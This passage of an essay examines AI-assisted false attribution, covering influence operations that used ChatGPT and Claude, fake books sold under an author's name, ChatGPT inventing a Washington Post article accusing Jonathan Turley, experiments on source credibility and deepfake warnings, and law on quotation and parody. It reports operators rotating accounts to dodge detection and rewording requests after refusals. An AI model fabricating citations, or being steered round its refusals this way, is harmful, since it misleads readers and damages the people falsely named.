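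In October 2026, OpenAI described two further operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was a Russian operation targeting Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The operators also said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist.

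Their account needs some caution, because NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused. But a Peruvian outlet did report one such school event, and a Polish report about it prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real publications. The operators wrote drafts, asked ChatGPT to check them against an outlet's submission guidelines, and had it write the email to the editor. They didn't steal anyone's name, and the outlets did publish the articles, so the table distinguishes this case from the fake Euronews story. The table also includes a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency.

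| Case | Author | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Euronews story | Real, but did not write it | Real, but did not publish it |
| Bogus Bylines | Invented | Real, and published it |
| French agency's network | Invented | Invented |

Only the fake Euronews story is false attribution in the strict sense.

According to NPR, OpenAI found that false narratives placed in established media appeared to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts. One outlet that ran the Iranian operation's articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the operation's social media comments drew little response.

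### Books under living authors' names

Some impersonators only want to sell something. In August 2023, Jane Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, complained on her blog that Amazon was selling about half a dozen books under her name that she had not written. Some also appeared on her profile at Goodreads, a book-review site that Amazon owns. She believed AI had written them, because they read like answers she had got from ChatGPT.

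Amazon asked Friedman for a trademark registration for her name. She had none, and Amazon told her it would not remove the books. It removed them only after her post attracted wide attention. An author with fewer readers might not have been able to get them removed.

The next month, Amazon's self-publishing service began requiring anyone uploading a book to disclose to the company whether it contained AI-generated text, images or translations. It also limited each account to three new titles a day. Neither measure deals directly with stolen names. The disclosure doesn't address whether the person named on the cover agreed to the book, and Amazon didn't show the disclosure to buyers. The limit would slow someone uploading hundreds of titles, but a seller could still have listed six fake Friedman books in two days.

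Selling a fake book is easier than running a fake newspaper because an online bookshop handles publication and distribution. Its search results and author pages direct a well-known writer's readers to the forgery. The seller needs only a cover and enough text to fill a book, and the text used to be the more expensive of the two.

### Would refusal change anything?

One argument against refusing to write forgeries is that the forger can get the text elsewhere. He can write it himself, use another company's assistant, or download an open model (one whose weights anyone can copy and run), where no company can monitor him or cut him off. On this view, readers see the same forgery anyway, and refusing only annoys honest users whose requests look similar.

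There is evidence for this view. Doppelganger shows that copying newspapers doesn't require an AI assistant, and OpenAI said that the operations it exposed in October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models. One group that OpenAI had already disrupted also appeared in an Anthropic threat report.

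Substitutes would make refusal pointless only if they were about as cheap, fast, fluent and safe for the forger, and the evidence suggests that often they are not.

Some of these operators work in countries where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models. The Russian and Iranian groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, and some registered with foreign phone numbers. One man in Bangladesh, who produced fake news for livestreams, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. People probably wouldn't go to this trouble if an open model served them equally well. But some may not have known how to run one, and those who did switch to open models don't appear in the companies' reports.

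The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At an hour per article, one person who knew all the languages would need roughly five years of full-time work to write them. But Anthropic found little sign of real readers, so blocking the articles, despite their number, probably would not have prevented much deception.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found mostly poor work, including bad grammar and generic websites. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranian operators effort but also helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He thinks a similar operation would have struggled to do that a few years ago. Good English matters most when an editor reads the text before publication.

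Besides good English, trust in the sender helped get at least one of the articles published. Mina recounts how a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the seven invented journalists, reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida. Its publisher found the column thoughtful, and he didn't check who Hoskins was because he trusted the organisation that sent it, which had supplied the paper for years.

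**Detection.** A company can see how people use its assistant, but not what a forger does with an open model on their own computer. The Russian operators had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and Linvill said that this shortcut "helped get them caught". Banned users do move elsewhere, but other companies can find them there. For example, a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

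An AI company can see the requests its assistant refuses, and it can investigate the accounts behind them without supplying the forgery. Refusals might drive forgers to open models, where the company can't see their requests. But if the assistant complied to keep forgers under observation, it would also help the ones nobody catches.

The evidence is less clear on what forgers do after a refusal. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants because he wanted security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to claims from anonymous sources. In Malaysia, an operator met several refusals and negotiated milder wording so that he could continue building a system for manipulating elections. Neither gave up, but the refusal in the first case may have protected the people the operator wanted to name.

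An assistant also needs some sign of what the text is for before it can refuse. An instruction to pose as a particular activist to his contacts makes the purpose clear, but a request to shorten an article and give it a local angle doesn't, even if the user later publishes the result under a false name. Anthropic uncovered the French network by investigating the account and linking the websites, and would have missed much of it if it had looked only at single requests.

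The argument that forgers could just use a competitor's assistant is also partly self-fulfilling, because they can always find a willing one if every company acts on that argument. Most companies' rules on impersonation already require them to refuse, and if they do, forgers have to rely on open models and their own work.

None of this evidence measures how many forgeries refusals prevent. That would require comparing forgers who were refused with similar forgers who weren't, which the published cases don't do. Most of these cases come from companies describing misuse of their own products, and they leave out forgers who gave up at once or used open models from the start. Engagement figures count views and replies but don't measure how many people believed what they saw.

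The cases also involve professionals with money, time and several tools. Someone who wants to embarrass a local columnist may have none of these. A refusal might make him drop the idea, or he might write the 200 words himself.

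## Who is harmed by a false attribution, and how

If someone posts a fake Mara Ellwood column that makes her look cruel or foolish, the harm to her is obvious. It is harder to say what is wrong with a fake column that is sensible and accurate. The case against false attribution has to cover that example too, and it rests on three premises:

1. People and outlets have an interest in controlling which statements carry their names.
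2. Readers rely on names to decide what to believe and whom to ask about it.
3. A false attribution damages both the named party and the reader, even when the words are harmless or true.

If all three hold, there is always some reason not to write a false attribution. The argument doesn't settle how strong that reason is, and other reasons could outweigh it.

### Testing the premises

A sceptic about the first premise can point out that nobody owns their reputation, because it consists of other people's opinions. Those people don't need Ellwood's permission to criticise her or guess wrongly at her views. An outlet's claim seems even weaker, since a newspaper has no feelings to hurt and may only be protecting its sales.

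But the premise concerns the responsibilities that Marsili attaches to an assertion, which are narrower than reputation. A critic who writes that Ellwood is wrong about water charges takes on those responsibilities himself, while someone who writes as Ellwood assigns them to her. This is why people object to finding their name on a petition they never signed, even one they would have signed. The same reply applies to newspapers, because an editor must handle the complaints whatever the paper's motives are.

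The second premise is an empirical claim, and some experiments count against it. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, showed people headlines about strangers on the websites of trusted and distrusted German news outlets. Participants judged a stranger more harshly after a negative headline, whether the outlet was trusted or distrusted. If readers are swayed by an accusation regardless of its source, a forger gains little by using a trusted name. Other experiments find that names affect belief, though usually not by much. Readers can also use a name to identify whom to question, whether or not it changes what they believe.

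The fake column harms both the residents and Ellwood even if its figures are correct and she agrees with every word. The residents gain true beliefs, but they also falsely believe that Ellwood checked the figures, and they would have trusted the column just as much if the figures had been wrong. Ellwood gets credit for a good column, but she loses the choice of whether and when to speak. She may have been holding the story back until a second source confirmed it. If the council responds, she must either defend a text she didn't write or disown one she agrees with.

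This reply shows that there is damage, but not that it is serious. A fake column read only by the person who requested it misleads no one and does not harm Ellwood. The damage grows as more readers believe she wrote the column and as they rely on it more. It also depends on readers mistaking who wrote it, so the argument does not apply to a spoof that every reader recognises.

### Denials, searches and blame

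A named party who learns of a fake has to show that it isn't theirs. Ellwood can't easily prove that she never wrote a piece, even though she can easily show what she has written. The Courier has to search its archive before it can say that it never ran the column, as the Guardian's staff did in 2023. Each new fake means more of this work, which produces nothing for readers. The evidence for this burden is anecdotal. Outlets and authors have described their searches and complaints, but not how much time or money they spent.

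The evidence about whom audiences blame is better. In BBC research on British audiences, published alongside the EBU's study of news answers, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Audiences held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Ipsos separately surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI and Audiences*. In that survey, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

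Readers have some reason to blame the outlet. A reader who finds an error next to the BBC's name has to open the original report to tell whether the BBC or the assistant made it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK in which 37% did not realise that AI tools sometimes fabricate information or sources. Those people would naturally assume that the outlet had published whatever the assistant credited to it.

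The 42% figure records what people expect they would do, so it doesn't show that any outlet has lost readers or viewers over an assistant's mistake. Answers about trust in AI also vary a lot with the question. A third of adults said they completely trust AI summaries, but only 6% in the Digital News Report said they trust chatbots' answers. The BBC's question was also about errors in summaries, and people might blame an outlet less for an article it never published, provided they found out that it hadn't.

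### The article that accused Jonathan Turley

In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying who is responsible when chatbots generate false information. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and asked for at least five examples with quotations from newspaper articles. One example was Jonathan Turley, a law professor who often comments in the media. According to the answer, a former student had accused him of harassing her on a law school trip to Alaska. The answer quoted a Washington Post article dated March 21, 2018.

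In *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023), Turley explains that he had never taught at Georgetown, the university named in ChatGPT's answer, had never taken students on a trip of any kind, and had never been accused of sexual harassment. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reports that the newspaper could not find the cited article. It had mentioned Turley that month, but in a story about his former student, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. Volokh found that three of the five examples appeared to be false and cited nonexistent articles from several newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times.

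The false attribution harmed the Post as the named source and Turley as the person accused. Without a source, readers would have had reason to ask how a chatbot could know such a thing. The newspaper, date and quotation seemed to answer that question.

Turley had sometimes asked news outlets for corrections, but this time there was no journalist or editor to call. The Post could say it had never published the article, but it had nothing to correct. When Post reporters put Volokh's question to the free version of ChatGPT, it declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the accusation, and its listed sources included the USA Today column in which Turley had denied it.

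404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that ChatGPT later stopped responding to any prompt containing Turley's name. It displayed an error message and ended the conversation. Turley said he didn't know why, and that OpenAI had never contacted him. If this was a safeguard, it was a crude one, because it prevented ChatGPT from repeating the accusation but also from telling anyone about his actual work.

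It is unclear how much the accusation harmed Turley. He found it comical at first, then more menacing, because he was already receiving death threats and facing a campaign to get him fired. He does not describe losing any work over it, and the people known to have seen the original answer were checking it. But a chatbot shows its answer only to the person who asked, so Turley could not find out who else had received the same one. Volokh worried that people would look someone up before a job interview or a date and believe what they read. An applicant turned down for that reason would probably never learn of it, so the lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none.

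ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that when Volokh asked for comments online, many people told him that chatbot output is no more a factual claim than a message from a Ouija board. He replied that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a reliable source of facts. The experiment by Ding and colleagues gives him some support. Its 303 participants received 1,976 answers with citations and checked the citations in fewer than 10% of them. A single citation raised trust about as much as five did, so one invented newspaper article may be enough to make people trust a false answer.

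### How much a respected name adds

Vaccari and colleagues' result for the BBC, a rise of about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, is fairly typical of experiments with real outlets. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people in Germany headlines laid out like Facebook posts. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), headlines averaged 3.90 under the names and logos of trusted outlets, 3.49 with no source, and 3.43 under made-up outlets. The last two averages were not measurably different. This suggests that a forged headline is more believable under a real outlet's name than under an invented one.

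*The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 10,541 people rated misleading headlines. Adding the name of a real American outlet raised the average reliability rating from 3.35 to 3.57. This is a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, so the ratings of the two groups overlapped almost completely. Outlets that shared a participant's politics raised the ratings, while outlets from the other side had no effect.

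Traberg and colleagues found a far larger effect when they told people how credible the source was. They invented outlets and described each to 790 participants, with a graphic showing its credibility. Misleading headlines averaged 3.94 from outlets described as credible and 2.43 from outlets described as not credible, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations. Readers seldom see such a graphic beside a headline, and the test compared good sources with bad ones rather than headlines with and without a named source. The result suggests how much a name could matter to readers who are sure of the outlet's standing and are paying attention to it.

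Experts' names have a similar effect. In another of Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments, with 87 Norwegian students, statements from a relevant institution or journal averaged 4.36, against 4.06 with no source and 3.73 from a layperson with an unrelated job. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), people from 27 countries found medical posts more credible when the sender's display name included a professional title.

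A name may matter most when readers have nothing else to judge by. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries read obscure, pseudo-profound statements credited to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People rated the statements more highly when they were credited to the physicist, a result known as the Einstein effect. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, the difference was largest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in the statements under either name.

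The survey that Reeves describes found much larger differences for AI answers. Among people who completely trusted the outlet an answer cited, more than 90% trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who felt neutral about the outlet and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. But these are correlations, and someone who trusts the BBC may simply be more trusting in general. The survey was also done for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that AI companies need its members. The randomised experiments are better evidence, and they support only a modest form of the second premise, that a real name makes a false text somewhat more believable to some readers.

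### Whether a correction undoes the effect

Disclaimers do little to reduce the influence of AI-written text, at least in the form AI companies have used. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the article influenced readers about equally whether its byline named ChatGPT or an unknown human, "Alex Kennedy". ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes had no measurable effect. A longer warning, which explained why AI text can be biased or false, made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they had just read.

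In a second experiment, correcting the article's content did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the advance warning eliminated it. This is discouraging for Ellwood, because denying that she wrote the column addresses only its source, and the warnings about the source failed on their own. Spearing and colleagues didn't test a denial by a supposed author, which may well work better than a general warning about AI. Still, their results suggest that she should also rebut the column's false claims.

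Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a case closer to false attribution: a fake video of someone confessing. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official appear to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake, and others a genuine recording of an actor reading the same script. Before the video, participants saw no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific notice that this video was a deepfake. The table gives the share who judged the official guilty because of what the video contained.

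| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a control group, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, and only 10.4% judged the official guilty. The specific notice therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Of the 47 participants who saw either warning before the deepfake and accepted that the video was fake, 44.7% still relied on it to find the official guilty, so doubt about the warning doesn't fully explain the remaining effect.

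These groups had only 34 to 48 people each. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have judged him guilty only within the story. But Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same with 1,250 British participants and a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning weakened the accusation, but people who saw the video with the warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw it. Someone in Turley's position can therefore expect a denial to repair only part of the damage.

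### How an invention enters the record

A false attribution can also mislead people who never saw the original. A person who denies an accusation usually has to repeat it, which creates another page where a search engine can find their name next to the accusation. A model that draws on such a page can repeat the claim without the denial, as Bing did with Turley's own column. Human writers can also pass on fabrications, as Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum did with quotations their AI tools had invented.

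Repetition makes a claim more believable. In Nadarevic and colleagues' experiment with the Facebook-style headlines, participants gave an average rating of 3.73 to headlines they had seen a few minutes earlier and 3.48 to new ones. This was in addition to the effect of the source. In a further experiment, people who had read one headline gave a lower rating to a later headline that contradicted it, whoever published it. A denial nearly always comes after the fake, so people who have read the fake are less inclined to believe the denial.

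Borrowed names may also influence software. *Brand-as-Memory* describes tests in which a small open model rated the credibility of news images that were identical except for the outlet's name. The model's odds that the item was credible were more than 500 to 1 in favour when the source was the New York Times, and nearly 100 to 1 against when it was the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. An assistant with a similar bias could give extra weight to a forgery it finds on the web because it carries a trusted outlet's name. This risk is plausible, but the tests measured how a model rates images, not how an assistant uses search results.

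The spread of invented articles and quotations is the least measured of the harms to readers. Known cases show that these inventions get into books, newsletters and other chatbots' answers, but not what share of them spread this way or how long they last after someone exposes them.

### When people dismiss genuine reporting as fake

False attributions can also harm people who publish only the truth. Once readers know that an assistant can produce a convincing Courier article, a councillor whom the Courier has caught taking bribes can claim that the real article is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

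*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an inference by the audience. The deniability of a genuine recording is the probability that the audience assigns to its being fake. The same reasoning applies to text. If residents think that one in twenty Courier clippings online is forged, and they have no other clue, a genuine clipping about the councillor has 5% deniability. If they think that three in ten are forged, it has 30%, even though nobody has tampered with it. The work also cites research in which fabricated news had only a small persuasive effect. If that is right, the main harm from fakes may be that they give people an excuse to disbelieve what is real.

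The best evidence that such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by a hypothetical response from the politician. Falsely calling the report misinformation won more support than apologising or staying silent, and it did so across party lines. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

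That difference is consistent with the role of names in written news. A viewer can see at least some of the evidence in a video, while a reader of a written report mostly has to trust the outlet, and the denial is aimed at that trust. But the experiments predate today's video generators, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

The harm also has limits. The false denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. Schiff and colleagues tested whether denials work, but not whether the spread of AI forgeries makes them more effective.

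Clark and Lewandowsky's results bear more directly on that second question. A false notice that the genuine recording was a deepfake cut the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. Even the general reminder lowered participants' belief in the official's guilt, although it didn't make them more likely to say that the video was fake. In a later experiment with a different video, however, the false notice reduced belief in a genuine confession only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance.

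*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a denial can have procedural value in international criminal courts even if it doesn't persuade the judges. A hypothetical commander, for example, might respond to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned his voice. A newsroom could face the same problem. The Courier can prove that its report on the councillor is genuine by confirming that it published the article, but to prove that the quotations in it are genuine, it might have to produce notes or recordings from people to whom it promised anonymity.

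## Pastiche, parody and quotation: where imitation becomes false attribution

False attribution causes harm when readers are misled about who wrote the words. Much writing uses a real person's name or voice without misleading them, and an assistant that refused all of it could not quote a politician or write a sketch about one. The table sorts six kinds of text by whose words a reader takes them to be, with Mara Ellwood as the named person.

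| Kind of text | Whose words the reader takes them to be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Ellwood's, as she wrote or spoke them | Ellwood wrote: "The council should think again." |
| Paraphrase | The writer's, reporting a claim Ellwood made | Ellwood wants the council to reconsider. |
| Pastiche | An imitator's, openly in Ellwood's manner | A column headed "After Mara Ellwood" |
| Parody | An imitator's, commenting on Ellwood or mocking her | A send-up in which she wants a licence for every kettle |
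| Fiction about a real person | A storyteller's, spoken by a character | A short story in which Ellwood shouts at the mayor |
| Forgery | Ellwood's, though she had no part in them | The fake clipping |

Quotations and paraphrases report what Ellwood said, so they can be wrong about it. Pastiche, parody and fiction don't report anything she said, and they deceive nobody as long as readers realise this. A forger relies on readers not realising it, so the same text can change from pastiche to forgery depending on what readers understand.

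### Why anyone may copy a style but not a signature

A signature commits someone to the words in a way that a style does not. If a stranger publishes a column under his own name using Mara Ellwood's short sentences and kitchen examples, readers may find it derivative, but they will complain to him if they doubt the figures. If he signs the column "Mara Ellwood", they will complain to her, even if it is written in a completely different style. Many people may share a style, and most writers learn partly by copying.

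Copyright law makes a similar distinction. It protects an author's expression but not the author's style, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon point out in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025). The distinction isn't perfectly clear. Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the EU's highest court, warned that closely imitating a single work's style may involve borrowing elements that are original in combination, according to The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026).

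Leaving off the byline doesn't always prevent false attribution, because readers may treat style as evidence of authorship. Someone could post an unsigned imitation of Ellwood's column in the residents' group with the comment "Guess whose column the Courier refused to print". The post wouldn't name her, but regular readers would think she wrote the column, as the poster intends.

Chakrabarty and colleagues object to unrestricted imitation for a different reason. They argue that cheap AI imitations could take sales from the writers whose books trained the model, and they suggest that developers block non-parodic imitations of individual authors' work. That may be a good reason to restrict imitation, but the harm comes from competition and from copying the books for training, and would occur even if every imitation were clearly labeled.

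### How exact a quotation has to be

The best-known legal answer comes from *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case in the US Supreme Court. Janet Malcolm, a writer for the New Yorker, had interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom the Sigmund Freud Archives had dismissed. Her article consisted largely of long quotations in which he came across as vain and reckless. Masson sued, and six of the disputed passages reached the Court, none of which appeared word for word in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said she had taken notes of other, unrecorded conversations, but at that stage the judges had to assume Masson's account was true.

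Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, other than to correct grammar or syntax, has published a deliberate falsehood. The lower court had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what he had said. The US Supreme Court rejected both positions and held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it produces "a material change in the meaning" of the statement.

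| In Malcolm's article | On the tapes | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Senior colleagues saw Masson as "an intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior" for them to be seen with him | A jury could find a material difference |
| He chose his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No material difference |
| He didn't know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He said it because he believed it | Material difference |

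The Court's reason for rejecting "rational interpretation" also applies to AI assistants. Quotation marks show readers that they are getting the speaker's statement and not the writer's reading of it. If writers could put their interpretations in quotation marks, readers couldn't tell the two apart. An assistant's summary of a speech, however good, is an interpretation, and putting its sentences in quotation marks, as Peter Vandermeersch did in his newsletter, presents that interpretation as the speaker's own words.

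The judges also explained why invented quotations can hurt more than criticism. People rarely say discreditable things about themselves unless they are true, so readers easily believe a quotation in which someone sounds arrogant or admits a crime. Such a quotation can do harm without containing a false fact. A report that Masson predicted he would be called the greatest analyst since Freud could damage him whether or not he deserved the title.

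Five of the six passages went back for trial. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but found that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

The "material change" test determines when a public figure can win a libel case, which is a narrower question than whether a quotation is accurate. Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a quotation from Sharon Graham. Its version would probably pass the test because it kept her meaning and did not harm her reputation, but it still misinformed readers about the words she had used.

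Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with the majority on this point. In his view, a reporter who attributes words to a speaker, knowing the speaker didn't use them, has told a knowing falsehood, whether or not the meaning changes. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He added that a writer who isn't sure of the words can leave out the quotation marks.

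The majority reasoned that interviewers reconstruct speech from notes, and that even with a recording they have to punctuate it and make rambling remarks readable. A New York Law Journal column on the ruling conceded that most journalists change quotations much of the time, without malice. These are good reasons not to punish reporters for small changes, but few apply to an assistant that has the source text in its input and can copy from it. So White's rule is better for assistants, even if it would be too strict for libel law.

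Exact quotations can mislead too. In a later case, a broadcaster showed a preacher named Price apparently boasting about his wealth, but in the original sermon he was speaking as a hypothetical character. LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* explains that the appeals court applied the reasoning in Masson and compared what the clip conveyed with what Price had meant. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ellwood. If she writes "A flat charge is perfectly fair, or so the councillors tell us", quoting only the first six words would misrepresent her opinion.

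### Tidied grammar, translation and "she would say something like"

Suppose Ellwood says on local radio, "The council, they've not, I mean, nobody's asked the pensioners." A newspaper could print "Nobody's asked the pensioners", because readers know that reporters cut false starts. Changing it to "The council failed to consult older residents" would make a columnist's remark sound like a press release. Corrections need more care when the slip is itself informative. The Supreme Court accepted that a journalist might silently fix an obvious misstatement, such as one name used for another. But if a minister confuses two countries while explaining his policy on them, the mistake is newsworthy. An assistant quoting published text has no reason to tidy it, since it can cut words and mark the gap.

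A translated quotation can't match the original word for word. Readers who see a Spanish minister quoted in English will assume that someone has translated her, and they can fairly expect each phrase to correspond to something she said. An assistant can meet this expectation by translating closely and noting that it has translated the quotation. An assistant can also misquote someone by translating a quotation back into its original language. If a Spanish paper translates Ellwood's column and an assistant turns the Spanish back into English, the result may keep her argument but hardly any of her phrases. Only her original English wording belongs in quotation marks.

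A writer who uses the phrase "she would say something like" is offering a guess. The Supreme Court discussed a California case in which a television reviewer had made up a conversation between a station executive and a producer. The state court found that no reasonable reader would think the executive had really said it. The justices added that acknowledging a work as docudrama or historical fiction may also show readers that its dialogue isn't a record of what people said.

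So an assistant may guess at Ellwood's reaction to a new charge without attributing words to her, if it makes clear that it is guessing. Indirect speech is safer, as in "She would probably object, because in March she criticised flat charges", which gives the student a reason he can check. If the assistant writes a vivid sentence in quotation marks instead, the student may paste it into his essay without the words "something like". The guess can also sound exactly like her but be wrong about her views.

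### The spoof diary that named its real writer

Alan Clark was a British Conservative politician whose published diaries had made him famous as a writer. From March 1997 the London Evening Standard ran a weekly parody by the journalist Peter Bradshaw under the heading "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", changing "Election" to "Political" after the election. The newspaper printed Clark's photograph beside the heading and stated in a line below it that Bradshaw, whose name was in capitals, was imagining how Clark might have recorded events. Clark sued the newspaper's publisher and won in January 1998.

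According to O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, Mr Justice Lightman had to decide whether a substantial number of readers had been or were likely to be misled "more than momentarily and inconsequentially". He concluded that they were. The heading and photograph pointed to Clark as the author, while the introductory line pointed to Bradshaw, and many readers would think Clark had written the column. The judge gave particular weight to evidence of how closely people read the newspaper, especially the introductory line. He did not rely on the witnesses who had been deceived, though their evidence was consistent with his conclusion.

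The newspaper argued, reasonably, that only a small minority of readers could be misled, according to The Independent's *In the courts*. Any parody will fool someone, and a rule that protected the least attentive reader would allow very little parody. But Lightman was concerned with a substantial number of readers, and he held that it was no defence that they would have seen the truth had they been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent", as The Independent quoted him. A newspaper can't expect hurried readers to study the small print when it designed the heading to catch their attention.

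*Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, a digest of the judgment, adds that the parody relied on creating just enough confusion but had created too much. A correct label failed because it had to counter the newspaper's own, more prominent heading, which attracted readers by suggesting that Clark had written the piece.

The judge let the Standard continue the parody so long as it did not attribute the column to Clark and made it sufficiently clear that Bradshaw was the author. The editor, Max Hastings, promised a special edition of the column for the next day under the heading "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph.

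### Parody without an announcement

The Onion, an American satirical website, defended unlabelled parody in a brief to the US Supreme Court in October 2022. The brief supported Anthony Novak, who in 2016 had created a Facebook page in the name of the Parma, Ohio, police department. Weintraub's *Area Man Defends the Rights of Satirists* (2022) describes his posts, which advertised a "Pedophile Reform event" and a scheme to starve homeless people so they would leave the area. The police seized his phone and laptop and arrested him for disrupting their work. Engadget's *'The Onion' filed a real brief with the Supreme Court supporting man* reports that he had written about half a dozen posts in 12 hours and spent four days in jail. After his acquittal he sued the officers and the city.

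The Onion argued that this kind of joke works only if readers take it seriously at first. A parodist borrows the form of the thing he mocks, such as a police notice. When the content becomes absurd, readers realise what they are reading, and the solemn form itself starts to look ridiculous. An announcement at the top spoils the joke because readers never take the text seriously. The Onion concluded that the legal test should be whether a reasonable reader would eventually recognise the parody, and that no disclaimer should be required. Its brief, though a genuine legal document, included some parody of its own, such as the claim that the website had 4.3 trillion daily readers.

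The Onion's argument conflicts less with the Clark judgment than it appears to. The Onion needs readers to be fooled for a moment, and Lightman discounted momentary deception. But The Onion has in mind someone who reads to the end and thinks about the piece, while Lightman had evidence about people who glance at a newspaper on the way home. Bradshaw's diary was also meant to sound like something Clark would write, whereas no police force advertises a plan to starve people. The more plausible a parody is, the more it needs some other signal that it is a parody.

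Novak's case was also less simple than the brief made it seem. The federal appeals court that ruled against him noted that he had deleted comments calling his page fake and had copied the real department's warning about an impostor onto it. The warning may have been part of the joke. Deleting the comments is harder to defend, because it kept readers from realising that the page was fake, and The Onion itself says parody depends on that realisation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it never ruled on the argument about labels.

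On this argument, an assistant's signal can be an absurd premise, a silly name for the newspaper, or a heading like the one Hastings promised, which was both a label and a joke, rather than a solemn notice. But some readers don't get the joke, and AI systems can now mistake satire for fact too, as when Gemini presented a line from a satirical Radio France programme as factual reporting.

### What "pastiche" means in EU copyright law

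The EU's Court of Justice defined pastiche in April 2026, in its second ruling on a dispute that had lasted more than 20 years. The producer Moses Pelham's company had released a song, "Nur mir", that looped about two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. EU law lets member states allow such borrowing without permission for caricature, parody or pastiche, and the German courts needed to know what pastiche covers.

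According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes one or more existing works, differs noticeably from them, and uses some of their characteristic protected elements to engage with them in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such. The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The exception doesn't cover every creative reuse, and it excludes plagiarism and concealed imitation.

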